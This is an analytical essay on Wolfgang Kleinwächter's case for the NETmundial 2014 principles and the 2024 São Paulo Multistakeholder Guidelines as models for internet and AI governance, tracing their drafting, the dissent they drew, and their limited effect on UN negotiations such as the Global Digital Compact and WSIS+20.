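# Wolfgang Kleinwächter on NETmundial and NETmundial+10 as models for AI governance

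## NETmundial 2014 and what Kleinwächter saw in it

Internet governance is the making of common rules for how the internet develops and how people use it. Its oldest dispute is over who should make them. In a multilateral process, such as the UN General Assembly, only governments decide, while a multistakeholder approach also includes companies, civil society and technical and academic experts. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, professor emeritus of internet policy at the University of Aarhus in Denmark, has long argued for the multistakeholder approach and now also recommends it for artificial intelligence. He bases much of his case on two meetings in São Paulo. NETmundial adopted a non-binding statement of principles and a roadmap in April 2014, and NETmundial+10 adopted guidelines for running multistakeholder processes in April 2024.

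Kleinwächter took part in much of the history he describes. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed him to the Working Group on Internet Governance, where he served from 2003 to 2005, according to the Internet Governance Forum's biography, *Wolfgang Kleinwaechter*. From 2013 to 2015 he sat on the board of ICANN, the private non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. From 2014 to 2016 he was Special Ambassador of the NETmundial Initiative, a body that grew out of the São Paulo meeting. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's profile, *Wolfgang Kleinwächter*, lists both posts.

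Kleinwächter's biographies do not mention any role in running the 2014 meeting. The author's note to "NETmundial: Watershed in Internet Policy Making?", his chapter in Drake and Price's *Beyond NETmundial* (2014), lists his posts in detail, with none at NETmundial. His title of ambassador came from the NETmundial Initiative, and he described that appointment as recent in *NETmundial Initiative Taking Positive Steps Forward*, a February 2015 article for the industry website CircleID. He sat on ICANN's board during the preparations for the meeting, which ICANN's president had helped to call, so he wrote about it as a well-connected supporter.

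### The dispute over who should lead

In the late 1990s the US government set up ICANN as a private body in which governments only advise. China objected. According to *PINGO*, Kleinwächter's May 2014 article for CircleID, China argued at the 2002 launch of the UN World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) that private leadership was probably good for an internet with one million users, but that governments would have to take charge once it had one billion. The US preferred ICANN, while China preferred the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency.

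Three years of negotiation followed. The Working Group, which included Kleinwächter, rejected leadership by any single group and proposed that governments, business and civil society work together "in their respective roles". In November 2005, more than 150 governments accepted its definition of internet governance in the Tunis Agenda, the summit's outcome document.

That definition has three elements. First, governance is multistakeholder. Second, the parties share "principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programs". Third, the scope is holistic, because these shared rules shape both the evolution and the use of the internet. The definition therefore covers privacy and online crime as well as the management of domain names. Kleinwächter later applied it to AI.

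Governments kept disagreeing about what it meant. In his chapter for Drake and Price, Kleinwächter treats the next nine years as largely wasted. Two UN working groups met about ten times and wrote several hundred pages without reaching a practical decision, while delegates argued over phrases such as "respective roles" and "equal footing". The summit had also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual discussion meeting open to every group, but it had no power to make decisions.

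### From Snowden to a text

In summer 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed the scale of American electronic surveillance. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, was among its targets, and that September she asked the UN General Assembly for a "civilian multilateral framework" for the internet. Two weeks later ICANN and other technical organisations, meeting in Montevideo, expressed similar worries but framed them in terms of multistakeholder cooperation. A week after that Rousseff met ICANN's president, Fadi Chehadé, in Brasília, and their conversation led to NETmundial. In Kleinwächter's account, they found the multilateral and multistakeholder approaches compatible. Governments would go on making treaties, but in a wider setting where other groups had a say.

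The Brazilian hosts prepared the meeting with committees of mixed membership. NETmundial's *High-Level Multistakeholder Committee* included ministerial-level representatives of twelve governments, three members each from civil society, business, academia and the technical community, and two from international organisations. A smaller executive committee set the agenda. NETmundial's summary of the contributions (2014) lists 188 submissions from 46 countries, with 65 on principles, 69 on the roadmap and 54 on both. The organisers then posted a draft online and received 1,370 comments.

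The meeting took place on 23 and 24 April. NETmundial's closing press release (2014) gives 1,480 participants from 97 countries, including people who joined remotely. The chair, Virgílio Almeida, spoke of more than 900 people, apparently those present in São Paulo. The hall had four microphones, one each for governments, business, civil society and the technical community. Speakers queued at their own group's microphone to make a two-minute statement, and the session chair balanced the time among the queues.

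The high-level committee finished the text on the last evening, in a session that people on site could watch. Two participants read it aloud, Almeida proposed that the meeting accept it by acclamation, and the audience stood and applauded. Kleinwächter calls this rough consensus, a practice he traces to the engineers who write internet standards. Under rough consensus, a text passes when participants broadly agree, even if some still object.

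Kleinwächter also writes that the meeting changed the draft only a little, but a comparison of the draft posted for comment with NETmundial's final statement (2014) suggests otherwise. The final text has a new passage on reviewing mass surveillance, a new principle on the liability of intermediaries (companies that carry or host other people's content) and a new clause on the rights of authors. It no longer has a phrase about equal technical treatment of all data, which came close to net neutrality, the rule that network operators should not favour some traffic over other traffic. One online commenter had complained that the draft did not mention democracy, and the final version refers to "democratic, multistakeholder processes".

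### The principles

The statement begins with human rights. The rights that people have offline apply online too, among them free expression, association, privacy and access to information. Further principles concern cultural diversity, a single unfragmented network, security, an open technical architecture, innovation without prior permission, and open standards. The process principles deal with how decisions come about. In substance they are these:

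- Multistakeholder: governance rests on democratic processes with meaningful and accountable participation by governments, the private sector, civil society, the technical and academic communities and users. Their roles and responsibilities vary flexibly with the issue.
- Open, participative, consensus-driven: stakeholders from around the globe take a full and balanced part in developing policy, and decide by consensus as far as possible.
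- Transparent: decisions are easy to understand. Processes follow agreed procedures, with clear documentation, and stakeholders develop those procedures together.
- Accountable: independent checks and balances exist, along with means of review and redress. Governments have the primary legal and political accountability for protecting human rights.
- Inclusive and equitable: institutions and processes are open to all interested stakeholders and work from the bottom up, including when they decide, without disadvantaging any category of stakeholder.
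- Distributed: governance runs through a decentralised, multistakeholder ecosystem.
- Collaborative: cooperation reflects the inputs and interests of stakeholders.
- Enabling meaningful participation: anyone whom a process affects can take part in it. Institutions help newcomers build the capacity to do so, especially those from developing countries and underrepresented groups.
- Access and low barriers: governance promotes universal, equal, affordable and high-quality internet access, including public access, with no unreasonable or discriminatory barriers for new users.
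- Agility: policies for access to internet services look to the future and stay neutral between technologies, so that they can accommodate rapid development and different types of use.

*Internet Governance Forum*, Kleinwächter's June 2014 report for the German journal *Vereinte Nationen*, lists the eight principles adopted in São Paulo but leaves out the process principles. Two years later, he made the process principles the standard for all the follow-up work.

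The roadmap calls for a stronger IGF with a mandate longer than five years, a more global ICANN, and regular public reports by internet governance organisations on their transparency and inclusiveness. It ends with matters that the participants could not settle, among them net neutrality, jurisdiction, indicators for whether anyone applies the principles, and the roles of the different stakeholders, "including the meaning and application of equal footing". The last item complicates Kleinwächter's view that NETmundial showed cooperation on equal footing to be "doable". The four queues gave each group an equal turn to speak, but the participants could not agree on what equality meant in making decisions.

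### The PINGO argument

*PINGO* stands for Principles of INternet GOvernance. Kleinwächter thought the roadmap too full of controversy for anyone to predict its fate, and expected the lasting effect to come from the principles. His argument starts in 2011, when the G8, the Council of Europe, the OECD and others all issued lists of internet principles. China and Russia put one into a proposal to the UN, as did India, Brazil and South Africa, and companies and civil society networks wrote their own. By 2013 there were more than 25 such documents. Each had the backing of only one stakeholder group or was limited in geography and substance. The result was "principle shopping", in which governments and companies cited whichever list justified what they were already doing. (Kleinwächter knew the genre from inside. He had chaired the expert group that drafted the Council of Europe's declaration,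 according to another Internet Governance Forum biography.)

He then compares the lists and estimates that about 70 percent of the principles were identical, 20 percent very similar and only 10 percent controversial. So a common text was possible, but the world lacked a procedure for making it universal and multistakeholder. In his view, NETmundial provided that procedure, and its statement condensed the earlier documents.

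Kleinwächter gives the figures in *PINGO* and repeats them in the German report, but neither includes the comparison behind them. The percentages also measure the wrong thing, because a disputed tenth can include most of what people care about. The fights in São Paulo were over surveillance, net neutrality and the role of the state. Russia and India are a particular problem for his argument, because both had sponsored lists that he counts among the 25 but refused to endorse the text he presents as a summary of those lists.

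The NETmundial principles are not legally binding, so no court can punish a breach. But Kleinwächter argues that because every stakeholder group supports them, they allow "naming and shaming". Critics could cite the principle of free expression against a government that blocks Twitter, transparency against governments that negotiate internet treaties in secret, and privacy against a company that ignores data protection law.

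Kleinwächter's precedent for the NETmundial statement is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which is also general and non-binding. Human rights groups turned it into a political instrument over the following decades. The declaration also lacked full consensus, since 48 states voted for it and eight abstained, including the Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia. Kleinwächter can therefore use the comparison to answer the complaint that a few governments dissented in São Paulo. It is weaker support for his claim that most governments back the NETmundial statement, because the statement was adopted by applause and, unlike in the General Assembly, nobody counted votes.

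In his August chapter, he turned from the principles to the meeting as a form of politics. He called NETmundial a "third way" that spared countries a choice between American surveillance and Chinese censorship. He also compared it with existing institutions. In the WSIS process, everyone may speak but governments decide, while at ICANN the board decides and governments advise. The IGF treats all groups equally but makes no decisions. NETmundial, he argued, also treated them equally but produced a result. He imagined the IGF identifying problems and a NETmundial-style process working out which body should deal with them, though he did not expect that process to produce binding law.

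### Who agreed

According to *PINGO*, all stakeholder groups adopted the principles by rough consensus, except the governments of Cuba, Russia, Saudi Arabia and India. The transcript of NETmundial's *Closing Session* (2014), however, shows that after the applause Almeida called on Russia, India, Cuba and a representative of several civil society groups, all of whom had asked to speak. Saudi Arabia was not among them, although it had pressed during the meeting for a special role for states. Monika Ermert's *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than "Rough Consensus"* (2014) reported that Russia, Cuba, India and the civil society group did not agree to the final document.

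The Russian delegate objected mainly to the procedure. He said that nobody could tell how the organisers had chosen the drafting committee or how the committee had chosen among the comments, that rules had changed during the event, and that every Russian suggestion had been ignored. He added that the text would erode state sovereignty and that Russia would not consider implementing it. India's delegate was milder. He had received the revised draft only shortly before, found new elements of "far-reaching consequence" in it, and had no mandate to accept them without consultation at home. He said the text lacked a commitment to representative, democratic and transparent governance and to more international institutions, and he would have preferred a chairman's summary. Some of this is hard to reconcile with the text, which uses both "democratic" and "transparent". Cuba wanted more weight for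 the UN Charter and asked that the discussion move to the UN.

Speaking for civil society, Niels ten Oever of the free-speech group Article 19 called the lack of any acknowledgement of net neutrality "deeply disappointing". He also said that the document did not condemn mass surveillance clearly enough and that its passage on intermediaries lacked due-process safeguards. Others in civil society were more positive. Stephanie Perrin, a civil society member of the high-level committee, endorsed his criticisms but thanked the hosts for a "heroic" process. Robin Gross of the organisation IP Justice, in *A Civil Society Perspective on NETmundial Final Outcome*, called the statement a remarkable achievement despite the losses. Kleinwächter lists only governments as dissenters and so leaves out the objections ten Oever raised before the whole hall, although it would be too strong to say that civil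 society rejected the text.

He came closer to answering it in August. In the chapter, he still counts only four governments with reservations, but he concedes that there was last-minute lobbying and some old-fashioned "horse-trading behind closed doors". He writes that civil society disliked the language on net neutrality and surveillance, Russia disliked the language on cybersecurity, and business disliked the paragraphs on privacy. He argues that because the drafting was open and every group took part equally, the outcome was balanced and left everybody "equal unhappy".

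Unhappiness on all sides is poor evidence that the statement was balanced, because it doesn't show who got what they wanted. In *World internet cup in Brazil* (2014), Ermert describes a long queue of company representatives, from Microsoft to AT&T, who wanted net neutrality left out, and it was left for later discussion. France and the American film industry got the protection for intellectual property that they wanted. Gross, who welcomed the statement, wrote that powerful interests had inserted or weakened wording at the last minute without consensus or even prior discussion. India's delegate had made a similar complaint about the new elements in the revised draft.

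Kleinwächter's account of the procedure as open is better supported. Jeremy Malcolm, a lawyer and veteran of these meetings whom Ermert quotes, thought that industry lobbyists could still dictate language in the small drafting groups. But they had to do it in public view, unlike the negotiators of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement of the same years. Ministers waited their turn at a microphone like everyone else, and the meeting produced a document after two days. So NETmundial showed that a mixed assembly can write a text quickly and in the open, but its participants were much less united behind the result than *PINGO* suggests.

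### What became of the statement

In August 2014 ICANN, the World Economic Forum and the multistakeholder Brazilian Internet Steering Committee proposed the NETmundial Initiative to continue the work. Reactions were mixed from the start. Kleinwächter recalled in a 2015 article for CircleID that some feared a rival to the IGF and others a "UN security council for the Internet". In early 2015 the Initiative's coordination council, with members from all stakeholder groups, began consulting the public on its terms of reference.

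The Initiative soon ran short of money. Its three founders had promised support only until 30 June 2016, according to the council communiqué that ITRealms (2016) published. The agenda for the council's Madrid meeting that February, which Domain Mondo (2016) reproduced, included an item on the "Financial & Political Consequences" of the withdrawal of ICANN and the World Economic Forum. Kleinwächter took a hopeful view in *Moving Forward Towards NetMundial 5+*, written for CircleID. He admitted that some of the Initiative's actions had looked "more top down than bottom up", an embarrassing fault in a body founded on the process principles. The Brazilian committee had offered to act as host, subject to its board's approval, and he hoped for a slimmer organisation that would monitor the São Paulo text's progress and hold a review conference in 2019.

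In the same article he credited NETmundial with wider influence: a calmer ITU conference in late 2014, the ten-year renewal of the IGF's mandate in December 2015, and progress in ending US government oversight of the internet's central address registry. The last claim is doubtful, since Washington had announced in March 2014, a month before the meeting, that it was ready to give up that role. He shows only that the other two came after NETmundial.

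Kleinwächter and the political scientist William Drake organised and co-moderated the review, *NETmundial+5* (2019), a two-hour session held on 25 November 2019 before the IGF in Berlin. Kleinwächter said that the outcomes had been significant as a first agreement without formal negotiation, and that they had inspired other bodies, such as the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, of which he was a member. He also said that governments were still missing from the discussions. When Drake asked whether the principles had been put into practice, the panellists agreed that they never truly had, according to Digital Watch's report of the session (2019). Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, pointed to a lack of monitoring. Naming and shaming requires someone to track who breaks the principles. The roadmap had called for regular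 reports from internet organisations, which might have helped, but Drake said that nobody ever produced them.

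## NETmundial+10 and the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines

By 2019, the 2014 principles had admirers but little practical effect. In May 2025, while moderating a workshop at EuroDIG, the European counterpart of the IGF, Kleinwächter said that a procedure had been missing. EuroDIG's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2025) includes the transcript. In his account, the Tunis Agenda supplied a definition and NETmundial supplied principles, but "the how" remained open. Everybody used the word "multistakeholder", he said, but meant different things by it, and some thought it enough to consult people and then decide. When governments negotiated, nobody knew what they would do with the contributions of companies, experts or civil society.

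Kleinwächter told the workshop that NETmundial+10 had closed this gap by supplying procedures. He also saw these procedures as criteria for measuring how well governments understand the multistakeholder approach.

### How the committee made the text

The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) hosted the meeting. The German internet industry association eco (2024) reports that CGI.br first gauged interest at the IGF in Kyoto and at ICANN, and that a focus group then recommended members for a High-Level Executive Committee. CGI.br's *NETmundial+10 Snapshot* (2024) lists 37 people on this committee: a chair, five co-chairs, 26 members from the stakeholder groups and a five-person "NETmundial Advisory Group". Kleinwächter had a formal role this time, as one of the five advisers.

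In his introduction at EuroDIG, Kleinwächter credited the Brazilian hosts and Jorge Cancio of the Swiss government, and did not mention his own seat on the committee. All five workshop panellists had also served on it. Most of the criticism that morning came from the audience.

The committee decided early to deal only with procedure, as Bertrand de La Chapelle, another of the advisers, told the meeting in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Results from the consultation and the NETmundial+10 draft outcome document* (2024). The members fully agreed to work on the tools for handling digital issues and to leave aside individual issues such as AI and misinformation. They wanted consensus on how to address problems, even if people disagreed about the problems themselves. That choice excluded most of the issues that had divided participants in 2014, such as surveillance and net neutrality,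 which helps explain why agreement came more easily.

An online consultation ran from 1 to 15 April 2024, and NETmundial+10's *Final Report* (2024) reproduces its questionnaire. Respondents rated 16 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, ranked 12 possible guidelines by importance, and answered ten open questions. The committee received 154 responses: 62 from civil society, 30 from academia, 27 from the private sector, 21 from the technical community, 10 from governments and 4 from intergovernmental organisations.

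Almost 90 percent of respondents thought the 2014 process principles were still relevant. A similar share agreed that stakeholders' roles vary with the topic and the phase of a process. Respondents were much more divided on whether most processes respect this flexibility, and on whether non-governmental groups had gained better access to multilateral processes since 2014. De La Chapelle praised the "remarkable degree of convergence" but reminded his audience that many people outside the room did not share their beliefs. The respondents had chosen to take part, and only ten answered on behalf of governments.

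Respondents ranked the guideline on giving stakeholders the information, resources and skills to participate first, and capacity-building last. A separate question asked which guidelines current processes were failing to implement, and capacity-building came fourth of the twelve. De La Chapelle presented the answers to this second question as the respondents' choice of the three most important guidelines, and the slide was also headed "Importance".

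The organisers published a draft dated 25 April, ten days after the consultation closed and four days before the meeting began. It already thanked "more than 800 participants" for their input over the two days of the event. The final statement puts the number at "more than 700", while CGI.br counted 641, including 422 who came to São Paulo.

On site, participants queued at five microphones, one more than in 2014 because academia now had its own, and spoke for two minutes each. Remote speakers had their own queues. Note-takers listed the points from three working sessions, merged duplicates, and sent the list to the committee without names or organisations. Two "pen-holders" per section then redrafted the text, and the committee worked on the result late into the night and through the next day. Its members read the final version aloud, paragraph by paragraph, as the transcript in Digital Watch's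 *Closing plenary* (2024) shows. Cancio later said the room had adopted it by "let's say, rough consensus".

### The thirteen guidelines

The Guidelines consist of 13 general guidelines and 12 process steps. They add practical instructions to the 2014 process principles, which the statement reaffirms. In plain words, the general guidelines ask an organiser to do the following:

1. Pay attention to differences in power, and give participants the information, resources and skills to take part effectively and over time. Make the process known and understandable, so that people can act on what they learn.
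2. Arrange informed discussion in which participants deliberate together. Keep the dialogue going at every step, because it helps to prevent conflict.
3. Treat everyone fairly in light of their needs, capacities and vulnerabilities. Participants take part on an equal footing, though their roles differ from issue to issue.
4. Follow the rule of law and respect international human rights principles.
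5. Open the process to people of any background, status or level of expertise, and respect their different languages.
6. Have all participants share responsibility for the outcome. Governments remain primarily accountable for protecting human rights, and companies have a responsibility to respect them.
7. Adapt to new circumstances, technologies and geopolitical conditions.
8. Provide a way to resolve conflicts, so that participants can reach decisions.
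9. Work across borders and stakeholder groups, and draw on local and regional perspectives.
10. Consider the long-term effects of decisions on human rights and sustainable development.
11. Develop participants' understanding and skills throughout, particularly in developing countries and underrepresented communities.
12. Cooperate with other forums to avoid duplicate work and share lessons.
13. Aim for practical results.

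The draft that NETmundial+10 (2024) issued before the meeting had 14 guidelines. The first did not mention power, and the final text adds "power asymmetries" to it. The final text also adds the passages on languages and on the responsibility of companies, and combines the guidelines on fair treatment and equal footing into what is now the third guideline. The 2024 text still does not define "equal footing", and immediately qualifies it by recognising different roles.

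At EuroDIG, Jordan Carter of the Australian domain registry auDA said that fair participation may require an organiser to seek out missing groups, pay for people who cannot afford to come, especially from the global South, and provide translation and interpretation. Valeria Betancourt of the Association for Progressive Communications added that each stakeholder group should decide for itself whose views count as those of its constituency.

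These measures all strengthen weaker participants, but no guideline restrains stronger ones, for example by capping the number of delegates from one company or by requiring participants to disclose who pays them. A large firm would therefore keep most of its advantage even in a process that fully followed the first guideline.

### The twelve process steps

Kleinwächter called the process steps a key element of the text. They take an organiser from the first idea to the review of results:

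1. Define the issue, considering the perspectives of all affected people as far as possible.
2. Identify the relevant individuals, groups, organisations and communities, inclusively and flexibly.
3. Engage them consistently throughout, by means such as consultations, surveys and workshops.
4. Publish clear and full information about the process, its aims and its outcomes, with accessible records.
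5. Ensure equitable participation, including by marginalised groups.
6. Facilitate open dialogue within and between stakeholder groups.
7. Draft an outcome on the basis of that dialogue, and consult the wider community on it.
8. Revise the draft in light of the feedback, and report how the drafters considered it and why.
9. Involve all relevant stakeholders in finding solutions, weighing trade-offs and reaching agreement.
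10. Submit the final outcome to the wider community, and give people a means to react if it conflicts with their interests.
11. Set up mechanisms to carry out decisions and hold participants to their commitments.
12. Monitor progress, evaluate the outcome and adapt the process.

Step 8 applies most directly to the practice of consulting and then deciding. Under it, a ministry that received 200 submissions would have to publish what it did with them and why. Ana Neves of the Portuguese government told the EuroDIG workshop that contributors normally never learn whether drafters used their comments. Wout de Natris, who coordinates an IGF group on internet standards, said of his own input in New York, "It worked, but don't ask me how." He had spoken there twice for two minutes, and later documents mentioned the kind of group he represents.

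NETmundial+10 itself met this standard only in part. The organisers published every contribution to the consultation, and the final report lists hundreds of proposals and comments, but it does not give the committee's reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Because the note-takers merged repeated points, readers also cannot tell how many people asked for a change.

Step 6 is also harder than it looks. Carter said that three-minute interventions at a microphone do not produce dialogue, and Betancourt criticised UN consultations in which speakers make two-minute statements one after another, sometimes with no government representatives in the room. Carter called NETmundial+10 a great example of dialogue, although its participants also spoke in two-minute turns. If it differed from those consultations, it was in the redrafting that followed.

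None of the 25 items in the Guidelines requires an organiser to record who objected to an outcome and why. The statement's section on multilateral processes does include this requirement, and treats documenting "dissenting and divergent views" as no less important than recording contributions. Multistakeholder processes that work by rough consensus need such a record just as much. The Guidelines also do not specify how much agreement is enough or who declares that a group has reached it.

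Accountability depends on guideline 6 and steps 10 to 12, but the organiser has to devise the mechanisms. The 2024 statement appoints no monitor, although Esterhuysen pointed out in 2019 that there was none. It recommends the IGF as caretaker of the Guidelines and suggests that later discussions there might develop metrics, assessment systems and toolkits. Notes from the second working session record both a call for clear metrics and the advice "let's not rush".

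### What the statement asks of governments

The statement recommends that governments in a multilateral process publish the scope of their work and a timeline of the main opportunities to contribute, report regularly on progress or the lack of it, and document how they evaluated and used contributions. It encourages them to appoint advisers or set up platforms, with adequate resources, to analyse contributions from agenda-setting to the draft text. It also calls for deadlines for carrying out recommendations and effective ways to take part in languages other than English.

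The section does not ask governments to give anyone else a vote. De La Chapelle made the same distinction when he presented the consultation, saying that its questions on multilateral negotiations concerned observing and contributing, not yet deciding. Step 9 calls for shared decisions, but the Guidelines serve only as "inspiration" for multilateral processes. Governments could therefore meet every request in the section by consulting others, deciding by themselves, and explaining what they did with the contributions. This is an improvement on silence, but it closes less of the gap than Kleinwächter's account implies.

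The statement uses the phrase "Internet governance and digital policy processes" throughout. The draft had used several terms, including "digital governance", "the digital realm" and "the digital world", and participants in the first working session repeatedly asked how they differed. In CircleID's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024), Jovan Kurbalija, director of the training organisation DiploFoundation, welcomed the combined phrase as an end to the confusion. The phrase also extends the 2014 principles beyond the internet, since the statement recommends them for "existing and emerging digital policy challenges".

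### Criticisms and replies

In their article *NETmundial +10*, Kaspar and Daniela Schnidrig of the advocacy group Global Partners Digital counted only 15 countries with government representation at the meeting (Kaspar 2024). Most of the government interventions came from Brazil, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, the UK, the US and the European Commission. CGI.br recorded 86 government participants on site, about a fifth of the total, so the problem was a narrow range of countries more than a shortage of officials.

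Kaspar and Schnidrig suggest several reasons. The Brazilian government had co-hosted the 2014 meeting, while CGI.br hosted this one alone and at short notice. The Snowden disclosures had given governments a reason to come in 2014, and by 2024 governments had many other places to discuss digital policy. Kaspar and Schnidrig still hope for a "slow burn" in which the text gradually influences other processes, and they point out that governments can adopt it later.

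The low attendance limits how much the agreement proves. Jeanette Hofmann, a co-chair of the 2024 committee, said that government endorsement gave the 2014 statement quasi-official standing, according to dotmagazine (2024). Kleinwächter's case depends on procedures that reluctant governments will accept, and a meeting dominated by supporters could not test whether they would. Some natural supporters were also missing. Participants in the session covered by Digital Watch's *NETmundial+10 follow-up and the implementation of outcomes* noted that members of the ICANN community and of the IETF, the body of engineers that writes internet standards, were absent.

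Marília Maciel, who helped draft the 2014 statement, raised a related problem at EuroDIG. Trade officials at the World Trade Organization negotiate over privacy, data flows and access to source code using documents the public cannot see. According to Maciel, some governments that defend the multistakeholder approach at the IGF did not support a proposal to open those documents. Kleinwächter agreed that one part of a government often does not know what another is doing.

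A second criticism is that the text does not name big technology companies, the global North or the global South. Cancio said that the committee discussed at length whether to mention them and decided not to do so explicitly. None of them is named in the 25 items, but other parts of the statement mention the global South several times. No part of the statement refers to the large companies by that description, although notes from the working sessions record complaints about the concentration of power in digital platforms. Cancio replied that the committee had these cases in mind when it used the general term "power asymmetries". Kurbalija reads the term that way too, and thinks the Guidelines address the "fake multistakeholderism" that results when trillion-dollar companies and marginalised communities simply sit down at the same table. But an organiser who prefers not to confront a powerful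 sponsor can easily read the term more narrowly.

The EuroDIG workshop itself adopted a message warning that, where power is unequal, consensus-building can silence minority voices or turn them into "a source of disruption", and that organisers should therefore identify and document differences. The drafting history lends some support to this warning. The preliminary text held that the "very clash of perspectives" generates solutions, but the final version replaced that sentence with one praising openness and a willingness to compromise. Organisers could largely meet the objection by applying the statement's rule on dissent in multilateral processes to their own processes.

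The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2024), an American digital rights group that contributed to the meeting, praised the statement for addressing power asymmetries "head on". It also argued that inclusion and legitimacy do not by themselves validate an outcome. Its example was the UN cybercrime treaty negotiations, which civil society could attend, though most of the real bargaining took place informally and in private. States there disagreed so deeply about human rights that consensus could have meant lower protection for everyone. EFF wants human rights law to set red lines when participants resolve conflicts, and it doubts that every issue needs global regulation. Guidelines 4 and 10 partly address this concern about human rights by committing processes to respect them. But Guideline 8, on resolving conflicts, contains no red lines, and nobody is responsible for rejecting an outcome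 that violates rights if it was reached through an open process.

Kaspar made a more technical objection at EuroDIG. The steps read as though they apply equally everywhere, but the first two should determine how an organiser carries out the rest. There is time for several rounds of comment on a global agreement but not on a response to a cyberattack, and not everyone needs to take part when experts discuss a software vulnerability. The statement says that "no one size fits all" but gives no method for adjusting the steps.

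### Use outside UN negotiations

The clearest practical plan comes from Switzerland. Cancio told the EuroDIG workshop that his office would assess the Swiss national IGF, a meeting of 200 to 300 people, against the Guidelines. The assessment would examine how organisers set the agenda, whether session formats are inclusive, and how feedback and reporting work, probably with a survey of participants. He planned guidance in English so others could repeat the assessment, and hoped to report results later in 2025.

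In June 2025, at the event recorded in Digital Watch's *Book Launch Netmundial+10 Statement in the 6 UN Languages* (2025), he said that the Swiss IGF was applying the Guidelines and that his office used the German and French versions in internal discussions. No results of the assessment appear to be public, so there is little evidence on whether following the Guidelines changes a meeting, even a small one whose organisers support them.

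Other uses are at an earlier stage. De Natris said that his IGF group was discussing how to apply the Guidelines to its own work. Sébastien Bachollet of the Internet Society's French chapter wanted to test ICANN against them, arguing that the internet community should use them itself before recommending them to others. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states, and ICANN's advisory committee of governments have both referred to the text. CGI.br has published it as a book in the six official UN languages and Portuguese. Maciel had complained that the full document was too long for busy officials, and NETmundial+10's leaflet *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* now presents the guidelines and steps on their own.

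Luis Fernando Castro, a former member of CGI.br's board, told the EuroDIG workshop that a bill in the Brazilian parliament would place the committee under the national telecommunications agency and so end its independence.

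## Whether the Guidelines change UN negotiations

National forums can adopt the Guidelines whenever their organisers wish. Kleinwächter's larger hope is that governments will use them in UN negotiations. Since the 2024 meeting in São Paulo, governments have completed two large digital negotiations at the UN: the Global Digital Compact in 2024 and WSIS+20 (the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society) in 2025.

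### The Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact (GDC) is a non-binding agreement on digital policy. UN member states adopted it by consensus in September 2024 as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. The GDC's five objectives cover digital divides, the digital economy, safety and human rights online, data governance, and the governance of emerging technologies such as AI.

The UN consulted governments and other groups in 2023 and 2024. Desiree Miloshevic, who works with RIPE NCC, the European registry for IP addresses, describes its written and spoken contributions in *How Global Digital Cooperation Entered Its Implementation Phase*. The UN published a first draft in April 2024 and a revision in mid-May. According to *Internet Governance Revamped* (2024) by CENTR, an association of European national domain registries, the changes showed that governments were willing to consult,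 and the revision added support for funding the IGF. But CENTR also said that governments still mainly controlled the drafting.

The compact led to a working group on data governance and two UN bodies on AI, the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The AI Panel, which has 40 experts, published its first report on 1 July 2026, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026). The Global Dialogue, a forum for governments and stakeholders, first met in Geneva, also in July. The General Assembly will review the whole compact in 2027.

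In *Internet Governance Outlook 2025*, written for CircleID, Kleinwächter criticised the procedure. Everyone could speak for two minutes, he wrote, but there was no procedure for handling these contributions in the final negotiations. He thought the Guidelines had come too late for the GDC but could still be useful for WSIS+20.

Negotiations on the Global Digital Compact (GDC) continued for months after NETmundial+10, and in May CENTR urged the negotiators to draw on the Guidelines. Saying the Guidelines came "too late" therefore excuses the governments too easily. They had time to improve the procedure, but many were occupied with a different question.

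Konstantinos Komaitis, who attended NETmundial+10, writes in DFRLab's *Internet governance interrupted* (2024) that a copy of governments' responses to the GDC draft began to circulate among participants a few hours after they had finished their text. The G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had spent more than a week preparing a joint response with China. Their response rewrote the whole section on internet governance and called for states to "equally participate in the management and distribution" of basic internet resources. Mexico had contributed some of the most controversial language, although it had hosted the IGF in 2016 and belonged to the Freedom Online Coalition.

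Komaitis is a committed supporter of the multistakeholder approach, and he was describing an opening position. The final compact recognised the IGF as the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance, so the bloc did not get everything it wanted. Still, its response shows the limits of the Guidelines. They help an organiser involve people in a decision, but the G77 and China were asking for more power for states, and better consultation would not have met that demand.

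### WSIS+20 as the first test

At the start of 2025 Kleinwächter suggested that the WSIS+20 co-facilitators, the two UN ambassadors who would lead the negotiations, should study the Guidelines. The General Assembly settled the basic procedure that March. CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on WSIS+20 review modalities* (2025) describes an intergovernmental process that would take stakeholders' input into account, modelled on the ten-year review in 2015. Because this format was already a decade old, it is hard to credit the Guidelines with the openness that followed.

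The negotiation was quite open at first. Kleinwächter traces it in *WSIS+20*, another article for CircleID. The co-facilitators, from Albania and Kenya, issued an outline in June 2025 and discussed it at the IGF in Norway, at a UN forum in Geneva and in consultations with stakeholders. A full draft followed in August and drew more than 100 written comments. The co-facilitators published a first revision on 7 November, consulted again and produced a second.

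They also set up an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board to connect the consultations with the negotiations. The board offered office hours, published statements and tried to bring governments into discussions with other groups, but few governments came. When the final negotiations began at UN headquarters on 9 December, governments did not admit the board even as a silent observer. Kleinwächter liked the idea but judged its success limited.

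The talks then nearly collapsed. By 11 December, governments had put most of the 127 paragraphs in brackets, which mark disputed text in UN drafts. The co-facilitators circulated a third revision and hoped nobody would object, but governments challenged 55 paragraphs and the United States said it could not support the document. A fourth revision over the weekend also failed. The President of the General Assembly worked out a compromise overnight and presented it on the morning of 16 December, as the closing high-level meeting began.

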